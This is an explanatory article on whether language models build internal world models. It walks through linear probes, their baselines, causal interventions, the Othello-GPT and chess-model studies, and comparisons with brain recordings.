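# Internal World Models in Language Models: Evidence from Linear Probes and Human Brain Recordings

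## What would it mean for a language model to have a world model?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar systems, is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers disagree about what such a network learns. It may store a great many facts about which words go together. It may also build an internal model of what the text is about, such as a map, a game board, or the situation in a story. Some researchers investigate this by reading and altering the numbers inside the network. Others compare those numbers with brain recordings from people reading or hearing the same text.

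### How a language model processes a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Training adjusts the network to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. This penalty grows as the probability the model gave the actual token falls. The training text carries no labels for roads, cities or people.

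Teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) complete the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too" in two ways, with "tired" and with "wide". The word "it" refers to the chicken in the first version and the road in the second. A good predictor should give both endings a reasonable probability and give "Thursday" almost none.

The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023). In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer, and researchers treat them as a vector, usually of a few thousand numbers per token. According to Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, the lower layers typically emphasise individual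 words and syntax, while deeper layers capture broader meaning.

Older programs such as Word2Vec and GloVe skip all this processing. They compute one fixed vector for each word, called a static embedding, from the other words that occur near it in a large body of text. The word "it" has the same static embedding whether the chicken is tired or the road is wide. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the example of "sharp", which has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a whole sentence, researchers often average the vectors of its words. This discards word order, so "the chicken crossed the road" and "the road crossed the chicken" get the same vector.

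A language model's activations are contextual embeddings because they depend on the surrounding text. Which parts of the text they can depend on varies with the model's design. BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, uses the text on both sides of a word, so its vector for "it" can differ between the two sentences. The GPT models process text from left to right, so their activations at "it" are the same in both sentences and can differ only from the last word, "tired" or "wide". Before the first layer, even a modern model has only a fixed vector for each token. Most names of people and places consist of several tokens, so the network has to combine them into a representation of the person or place in later layers.

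Three terms from neuroscience recur in the research on brains. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates these changes to within millimetres, but they lag the activity by several seconds. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records electrical signals from electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of a patient's brain, with millimetre and sub-millisecond precision. The language network is a set of frontal and temporal brain areas, mostly on the left, that respond selectively to language. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna, Wright and colleagues, 2026) located it by finding where a person's brain responds more to sentences than to lists of pronounceable nonwords.

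### From Craik's small-scale model to the present senses

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking consists of running a model. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will carry a train translates the bridge into symbols, derives further symbols from these, and translates the result back into a prediction about the physical bridge. This lets the engineer test the design before building it. Craik thought that brains do the same with patterns of neural activity, and that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives before it acts.

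Craik also defined a model as a system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". It need not look like the original. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a frame of pulleys and levers, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rose and fell with the water level at a given port. Craik added that every working model breaks down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it models.

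Early AI researchers built world models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about blocks on a simulated tabletop. The approach failed to scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had dismissed explicit models altogether. Neural networks revived the idea because they might learn a model from data.

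The best-known revival was Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They built an agent with three parts to play a car-racing video game. One network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. Another predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the agent's action and a memory of earlier steps. A small controller with 867 parameters steered the car using information from both networks. The agent averaged 632 points and wobbled on sharp corners when the controller used only the compressed frames. Adding the predictive network raised the average to 906, enough to solve the task. For a different game, they trained the controller entirely on the predictive network's output, which they called a dream, and then transferred the controller to the real game.

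This is a world model in the sense of a simulator, which computes the next state from the current state and an action. Many researchers use the term for just a representation of the world's current state. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted the literature by this distinction in *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) keeps the distinction and argues that, for physical systems, prediction should serve understanding. In October 2026, Zhu still found the concept "loosely defined" in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

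The computer scientist Jacob Andreas devised a scale that includes models between these extremes. Mitchell (2025) illustrates it with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A lookup table holds memorised answers to a fixed list of questions. A map lets its user work out which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show tomorrow's positions, but only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

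For language models, a useful definition covers the middle of this scale. A world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain and how that state changes, which the system uses to produce its output. The domain may be small, so a network could have a world model of chess without having one of kitchens.

### The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Even with a definition in words, people can misunderstand one another. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report seeing heated arguments in which it was unclear what the dispute was about. They therefore propose formal criteria, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner.

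The world, *W*, is a real living room. A camera turns the room into images; call this step α. A neural network turns the images into signals for the motors. Now cut the network at some layer, so that *f*₁ is the part before the cut and *f*₂ the part after it, with the activations in between. The candidate world model, *M*, is far simpler than the room: it is the robot's position on a floor plan. Two routes lead from the living room to a point on that plan. A person can look at the room and mark where the robot is (φ). Or one can go through the camera and the first part of the network, and then apply a function *g* that reads a position off the activations. The network contains the world model if both routes arrive at the same point:

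φ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α

In practice the match only has to be close, since hardly any network matches exactly. Both φ and *g* must be simple, because a complex enough *g* could work out the position itself, and the match would then reveal little about the network. Usually *g* is a linear probe, a linear function that researchers fit to read a chosen property from activations.

Even a simple *g* can succeed for trivial reasons, and much of the proposal is about excluding them. Suppose an equally simple function could read the robot's position directly from the camera images, for example because the camera stamped coordinates into the corner of each frame. Finding the position inside the network would then not show that the network had worked it out. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if a simple function cannot recover it from the input. The result would also be trivial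 if the network were trained to output the robot's position, since we would then expect to find the position inside it. A world model is "emergent" if a simple function cannot recover it from the output.

That leaves open whether the network uses the representation. Some activations might encode the robot's position while the network computes the robot's motion from others. So Li and colleagues add the causal criterion that some aspect of the output, here the robot's motion, must follow from the state of the model. Their example from language is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at another value it wrote unfavourable ones. The neuron therefore has a causal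 effect on the tone of the review, though it does not determine the next character.

These criteria are deliberately weak. They concern only the state of a domain and leave the effects of actions to future work, so they capture less than the simulator sense. They also allow a world model to be local, meaning that it holds for some kinds of input but not others. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. Ha and Schmidhuber's predictive network is called a "world model", but it does not necessarily contain one by this definition, and finding out would require examining its internals.

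### Three questions for the evidence

The disputes over language models become easier to follow once one keeps three questions apart.

A property is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations for items that researchers did not use to fit the probe. In the vacuum cleaner example, the probe must read the vacuum cleaner's position in spots where nobody calibrated the probe.

To test whether a model uses a supposed representation, researchers change the activations directly and check whether the output changes accordingly. For example, if they shift a robot's encoded position a metre to the left, the robot should steer as though it were there.

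*Does it stay coherent in new cases?* A vacuum cleaner might use its encoded position well until someone moves the sofa and the encoded position jumps across the room. Mitchell describes a real failure of this type in a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout. Its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels, which suggests it had learned particular arrangements of pixels, not a general concept of a paddle.

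Good performance on familiar cases is not enough to establish any of the three. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, yet few people would say that the table has a model of the game. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) make the point mathematically in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*. They treat data as generated by hidden variables, much as a changing board generates a list of moves, and define learning a world model as recovering those variables up to a simple transformation. Many functions fit the same data without error, but only some compute the hidden variables as an intermediate step, so performance on the data cannot be used to determine whether a network has learned a world model.

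Brain recordings mainly provide evidence about decodability. Researchers fit a regression that predicts a person's brain responses from a language model's activations for the same words. If the predictions are accurate, the activations carry information that the brain's responses also reflect. This does not establish whether the language model uses that information, or whether the brain and the model arrive at it in the same way.

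### The rival hypothesis

The alternative is that language models store associations between words, and that these associations are rich enough to look like a model of the world. Barenholtz gives a strong version of this view, starting from the linguist J. R. Firth's 1957 remark that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Towns in the same region appear in text with the same languages, customs and weather. People who lived in the same century appear with the vocabulary of that century. A story about grief shares words with other stories about grief even if the word "grief" never occurs in it. A network trained to predict the next word should give similar activations to text about related things, because similar words follow. If a probe recovers a rough map or timeline from those activations, it may have recovered only patterns in which words occur together.

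The hypothesis can explain the chicken example. In ordinary text, "tired" occurs with animals and people, and "wide" with roads and rivers. A network that has learned these patterns can connect "tired" to the chicken without representing a bird at the side of a road. The move from static to contextual embeddings does not refute the hypothesis either, since a language model can learn associations between whole contexts as well as between single words. Static embeddings contain only fixed associations, so Barenholtz treats their performance as a lower bound on what association can achieve, since a language model, with far more text and sensitivity to context, could achieve more by the same means.

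Neural networks have also taken such shortcuts before. Mitchell describes an image classifier that tended to call skin lesions malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers accompanied malignant lesions in its training data. Another system that appeared to judge whether one sentence implied another relied largely on how many words the two shared.

Theory gives the hypothesis only partial support. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that for a single task, under their measure of complexity, a direct solution is never more complex than one that goes through the hidden variables, so a bias towards simplicity would not lead a network to recover them. With many tasks, recovering the variables can be the simpler solution, because one shared representation may be less complex than a separate shortcut for each task. Predicting the next word in recipes, court reports and chess commentary is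 arguably many tasks. However, the theorems assume an idealised bias towards simplicity, and Zhang and colleagues find that recovery also depends on the network's architecture.

The hypotheses overlap more than the debate suggests. Li and colleagues note that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geography and social structure, so they doubt that finding such a model inside a network proves that the network learned it. They also think many networks may combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb. The most useful test cases are therefore those where word associations and the state of the domain favor different continuations. Suppose a story has established that the road is a narrow lane and that the chicken has grown to the width of a barn. A system that keeps track of the story should link "wide" to the chicken, even though the word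 is more commonly associated with roads.

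## What does a linear probe show, and what does it leave open?

A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover some property from a model's activations. To test for latitude, for example, a researcher gives the model the names of several thousand cities and saves the activations at one layer for each name. These usually come from the last token of the name, because a left-to-right model has processed the whole name only by that point. The researcher takes the true latitudes from an atlas, fits the formula to predict them from the activations for most of the cities, and checks its predictions on the rest. The language model stays unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when researchers first applied it to static word embeddings.

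### Fitting and scoring the formula

Write *h*ᵢ for the activations of city *i* and *y*ᵢ for its latitude. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, so its prediction is *w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*. Ridge regression, the usual way to fit a probe for a numerical property, chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w* · *h*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

The first term adds up the squared errors on the training cities. The second is a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without this penalty, a fit to thousands of correlated activations can have huge weights that cancel on the training cities but not on others. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero until the probe predicts the average latitude for every city. Researchers choose λ using the training data alone. Barenholtz, for example, tried 20 values between 0.01 and 1,000 and kept the one that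 best predicted each training item from the others.

In the following example, each city has only two activations, which are invented. The latitudes are real, to the nearest degree.

| City | Role | Activations | Latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | training | (−1, −1) | −1° | 0° |
| Hanoi | training | (−1, 1) | 21° | 20° |
| Istanbul | training | (1, −1) | 41° | 40° |
| Stockholm | training | (1, 1) | 59° | 60° |
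| Paris | held out | (0.5, 0.5) | 49° | 45° |
| Cairo | held out | (0.1, 0.1) | 30° | 33° |
| Dar es Salaam | held out | (−1.2, −0.8) | −7° | −2° |

With λ = 0, the best fit to the four training cities is 20*h*₁ + 10*h*₂ + 30, which gives the predictions in the last column. With λ = 1, the weights shrink to 16 and 8, and the prediction for Stockholm falls from 60° to 54°. The penalty does not help here because two activations leave little room for overfitting.

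The standard score for a numerical property is *R*², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from guessing the average every time. For the three held-out cities, the probe's squared errors sum to 16 + 9 + 25 = 50. Guessing their average latitude, 24°, would give 1,622. So *R*² = 1 − 50/1,622, or about 0.97. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For categories, such as parts of speech, researchers usually report accuracy.

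### Why only held-out scores count

Suppose the training cities have a third activation, which is 1 for Nairobi and Stockholm and −1 for Hanoi and Istanbul. The formula then has four adjustable numbers, three weights and a constant, and only four labels to match, so it can match any labels. If the four cities had drawn raffle tickets 8, 2, 14 and 40 respectively, 11*h*₁ + 5*h*₂ + 8*h*₃ + 16 would give every ticket number exactly, but it would be useless for predicting the ticket that Paris drew.

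The same holds whenever there are at least as many activations as items, barring coincidences such as two items with identical activations. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so an unpenalised probe could fit the telephone numbers of 4,000 city halls perfectly. A perfect score on the training items is therefore no evidence about the model. The only difference between latitude and the raffle tickets is that the formula for latitude may also work for new cities.

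Held-out scores can mislead too. They tend to rise with the number of activations, so Barenholtz also compared models after compressing each one's activations to 300 numbers. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best test score will overstate the result. To avoid this, researchers can choose the layer the same way they choose λ, without looking at the test items.

### Why linear, and what the linear representation hypothesis adds

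The probe has to be simple because a complex one could compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computation.

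Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. According to Belinkov, they argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That is right for measuring the amount of information, but for world models it matters more whether the network has put the information into a form that its later layers can easily use. Still, a linear probe's failure to find a property is only weak evidence that the property is absent, because the network may encode it in a nonlinear form.

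The linear representation hypothesis would explain why a tool as simple as a linear probe often works. In the version that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic popularised in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. An older example comes from word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Under the hypothesis, the model itself stores the property along a direction, which a successful probe alone does not show. If so, moving the activations along that direction should change what the model treats as true.

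*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are represented as directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week around a circle, and no straight line can put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday while keeping the other days in order. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample could be one of the features it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a given model, layer and dataset.

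In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between items that often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This result bears on the rival hypothesis of word associations, because linear structure may itself depend on how often words occur together. Whether frequency is the cause remains open.

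Even when a model represents a property linearly, the direction a probe reads need not be the direction in which the model stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear readout as separate assumptions. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). Because these directions overlap, a probe that reads "cat" without interference from "happy" must use the weights (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activations would add two units of "cat" and remove one of "happy". A perfectly accurate probe can therefore give a poor direction for changing a model's activations.

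### Baselines for a probe's score

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "chicken" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the more powerful one could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

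The control has drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it gives "love" the same tag whether the word is a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag, which is not the case in real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The control also suits words better than cities. Each city appears only once in the data, so a probe cannot memorise its label in training and reuse it in the test. Shuffling the latitudes should therefore bring the held-out *R*² to about zero, and if it does not, information has leaked from the test set.

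*An untrained network* has the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still carry information about the input words, which a probe can use. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through untrained layers, the probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. Judged by accuracy alone, training those layers seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 31.4 points for the second trained layer and only 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity when reading the trained layer.

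A baseline using *static word embeddings* measures how well fixed word associations predict a property without any processing of context. Barenholtz found that these associations carry considerable information about places and dates. The language model may still contain more than associations, but when the baseline does well, the probe's score is not evidence that it does. If the property belongs to a whole passage, the equivalent baseline is a classifier given only the text.

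*Holding out whole groups* tests for a subtler shortcut. If Marseille and Bordeaux are in the training set, a probe can do well on Lyon by detecting a French name and returning a typical French latitude. Holding out all of Europe prevents this, but a random split does not. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) applied the idea to logic. It used 30 argument structures, each written out in 20 different topics, and always tested the probe on a structure that was absent from its training data. Failure on a new group is harder to interpret than success. A probe trained only on dates up to 1815 has to extrapolate to reach 1950, and may fail even if the model's timeline is accurate.

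### Decodable but unused

A probe can pass every control without showing that the model uses the information it detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one network they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense from its activations with 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was the same for a network trained on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy on a similar network from 82% to 61%.

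Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from 2025, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe still scored the valid conclusion higher in 96% of all possible pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion. The model's output probabilities also reflected validity, because its preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for the valid conclusion in 89% of pairs. That preference was never weak enough for the model to answer "no", but shifting the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. So whether the model "used" the information depends on whether we look at its output probabilities or its answers.

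Larger models show similar gaps. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could often recover a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B, but that changing the activations along the probe's directions only weakly affected the model's word predictions. In two smaller Llama models, the probe recovered the category relatively well, and changes along its directions had a relatively strong effect on predictions. Examining the probe more closely is not enough to tell such cases apart. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and found that those most aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

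### Interventions and how they mislead

To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can change the activations and let the model continue from there. In the example above, the smallest change that moves the probe's estimate for Paris ten degrees north is to add (0.4, 0.2), since 20 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 10. If the model uses this latitude, it should now give a later time for sunset in June. It should still say that Parisians speak French, and a random change of the same size should not have the same effect. Researchers can also delete a direction (ablation) or copy activations from a run on another input (patching).

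Ablation can fail to remove its target. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model that stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), while the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). If the later layers read the second copy, the model's output does not change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not need *y*. In small networks that tracked brackets and other simple sequences, a new probe trained after the ablation was as accurate as the original in every case Jiang checked. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe beat chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by under 3%.

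Patching can produce the opposite error, an effect from a direction the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that turns an input *x* into the activations (*x*, 0, *x*) and then outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The first activation has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal. On the input 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the component along the diagonal between the first two activations from a run on the input 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the patch had fully succeeded, but the third activation is still 1.

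Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. The model had to complete sentences in which two named people go shopping and one gives something to the other. The correct next word is the recipient's name. Patching one learned direction in a component of the eighth layer removed 47% of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the whole component slightly increased that preference. Others dispute that the direction was dormant.

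Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of a model's state can have more effect than patching all of it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect tend to select such parts. In one test on movie reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. They recommend using the whole-state patch as the reference, so that a larger effect from a learned direction no longer counts as stronger evidence.

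An intervention can also create activations that no real input would produce. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common intervention methods produced activations that diverged from natural ones. This divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that the model does not normally use.

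### From activations to the world or to the brain

The labels in ridge regression can be brain recordings instead of facts about the world, such as latitude. Each label is then the fMRI signal from one small region of a person's brain while the person listens to a sentence, and the inputs are the model's activations for the same sentence. The equation is unchanged, but the result is called an encoding model, which predicts brain responses from activations. It needs held-out data and baselines for the same reasons a probe does.

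A good score means something different for brain recordings, though. With a probe, the researcher chooses the property in advance, so if the probe predicts the latitude of new cities, the activations carry information about latitude. A brain response may vary with word length, grammar, topic or the scene described, and the activations carry information about all of these, so a good score could come from any of them. Interventions also help less, because changing a model's activations can reveal what the model uses them for but has no effect on the brain of the person who heard the sentence.

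## Do models trained only on game moves reconstruct the board?

Board games suit both probes and interventions because researchers can compute the exact position from a list of moves, even though the list never shows it. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this reason and tested models through prompts. In a notation that gives a move's starting square and then its destination, researchers can end the prompt after the starting square and see which destination the model predicts. If a bishop stands on c4 and the prompt ends there, the model should predict only squares on that bishop's diagonals. Such tests can suggest that a model tracks the pieces, but they examine only its outputs.

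### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, examined the internals of a model trained on the moves of a simpler game, Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times in a game, it is easy to tell from the list of moves which squares are occupied, but harder to work out which player owns each disc.

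Othello-GPT has eight layers and 512 activations per token at each layer. Each token is a move, written as the name of a square. Li and colleagues trained the model from random weights on 20 million games of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or the layout of the board, so it started with no information that B4 and C4 are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. A copy trained on human games, of which they had only about 140,000, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

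Memorizing whole games does not explain the model's low error rate. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 20 million games that never opened with C5. On sequences absent from its training data, this copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than their 27% error rate on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong just 1.7% of the time after the model's seventh layer, compared with 26% on the random network. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

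In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls being unimpressed at this stage, because a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from a compressed record of the moves. The poor results on the random network only partly rule this out, since a random network may scramble that record more than a trained one does.

Changing the activations gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues picked a square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there. They edited the activations for the latest move from the fourth layer to the last, because later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour, and the change lasted only after further edits.

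The researchers scored each edit by comparing the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the model's eight highest-ranked moves and counted one error for each illegal move included and one for each legal move left out. Over 1,000 positions the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model. In another 1,000 tests, which used altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The model cannot have memorised what follows such positions. Edits like these may push activations outside their natural range, but damage alone would be unlikely to produce the correct moves for a board that never occurs.

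### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced black and white with "mine" and "theirs". Here "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. (Some accounts go by the player who has just moved, which only swaps the two words.)

Suppose a game begins with E3 and D3. Black's E3 traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White's D3 then traps the black disc on D4, because White already has a disc on D5. The table shows the board before and after White's move.

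| Square | Colour before | Label before (White to move) | Colour after | Label after (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | empty | empty | white | theirs |
| D4 | black | theirs | white | theirs |
| D5 | white | mine | white | theirs |
| E3, E4, E5 | black | theirs | black | mine |

D4 changes colour but keeps its label. The four discs that the move did not affect keep their colour but change labels.

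Converting between "mine/theirs" and "black/white" labels requires only knowing whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot do it. Let *s* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let *p* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when *s* × *p* = 1. Suppose the activations encoded *s* and *p* perfectly, and a linear probe called a disc black whenever *us* + *vp* + *b* was positive. The disc is black when *s* and *p* are both 1 or both −1. The probe's outputs for these two cases sum to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. The disc is white in the two cases where *s* and *p* differ. Those outputs also sum to 2*b*, so *b* cannot be positive. No linear probe can therefore classify all four cases correctly, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

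With the new labels, linear probes on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% with the black and white labels. Nanda and colleagues could now change a disc's owner simply by adding the new owner's direction to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02. They also found attention heads that drew only on every other move and so could separate one player's moves from the other's.

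*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar accuracies and shows that the board can be decoded even from a model with a single layer. These accuracies look less striking against a good baseline, since the new probes were already about 91% accurate after the first layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probe accuracy with a baseline board on which discs never change colour, so only accuracy above that baseline counts as evidence that the model computes the flips. On this test too, the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probes classify discs as "mine" or "theirs".

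Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious labels for a person looking at the board, but the relative labels are more useful for predicting legal moves because the rules are the same for both players. If nobody had tried the relative labels, the failed linear probes would still count as evidence that the model had no simple representation of the board.

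### Chess and the skill of the players

These methods had worked well on the Othello model trained on random games, but poorly on the one trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human Othello games, and turned to chess, where 16 million human games were easy to get. The chess models had 8 or 16 layers and learned to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of the points against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorised games.

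For each square, a linear probe chose among 13 states: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. It was right 99.6% of the time in new games, compared with 74.7% on a random network. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen then subtracted the direction for a piece that the model was about to move from the activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The unedited model's moves were illegal mostly because it went on moving the piece. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

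Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and concluded that in most of them the decoded board had no causal role in the choice of move. Their disagreement with Karvonen may be partly due to the choice of layer, because they read the board from the last layer, where Karvonen's edits barely worked either. When Karvonen edited only the last layer of the 8-layer model, 42.5% of moves were legal, compared with 41.0% without any edit and 85.5% with an edit to only the fifth layer.

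Moves in human games also depend on the players' skill, so an estimate of skill helps to predict the next move. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to the model's activations. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger model's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference cut it to 11.9%.

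The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where the score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The model had probably been predicting bad moves because the opening looked like bad players had played it.

### A board computed by local rules

A probe that decodes the board reveals little about how the model computes it. A person would work out the board by replaying the game and flipping the discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it would need one layer per move, and it has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

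In 2024 a group of student researchers examined individual neurons and concluded that the model instead combines many local rules, a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell describes one neuron that responds when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is correct if Black played A4, already had a disc on D4 and so captured White's discs on B4 and C4. It is wrong if D4 is empty and A4 was legal only because it trapped discs along another line, since the discs on B4 and C4 then stay white. In that case, other neurons have to outweigh this one.

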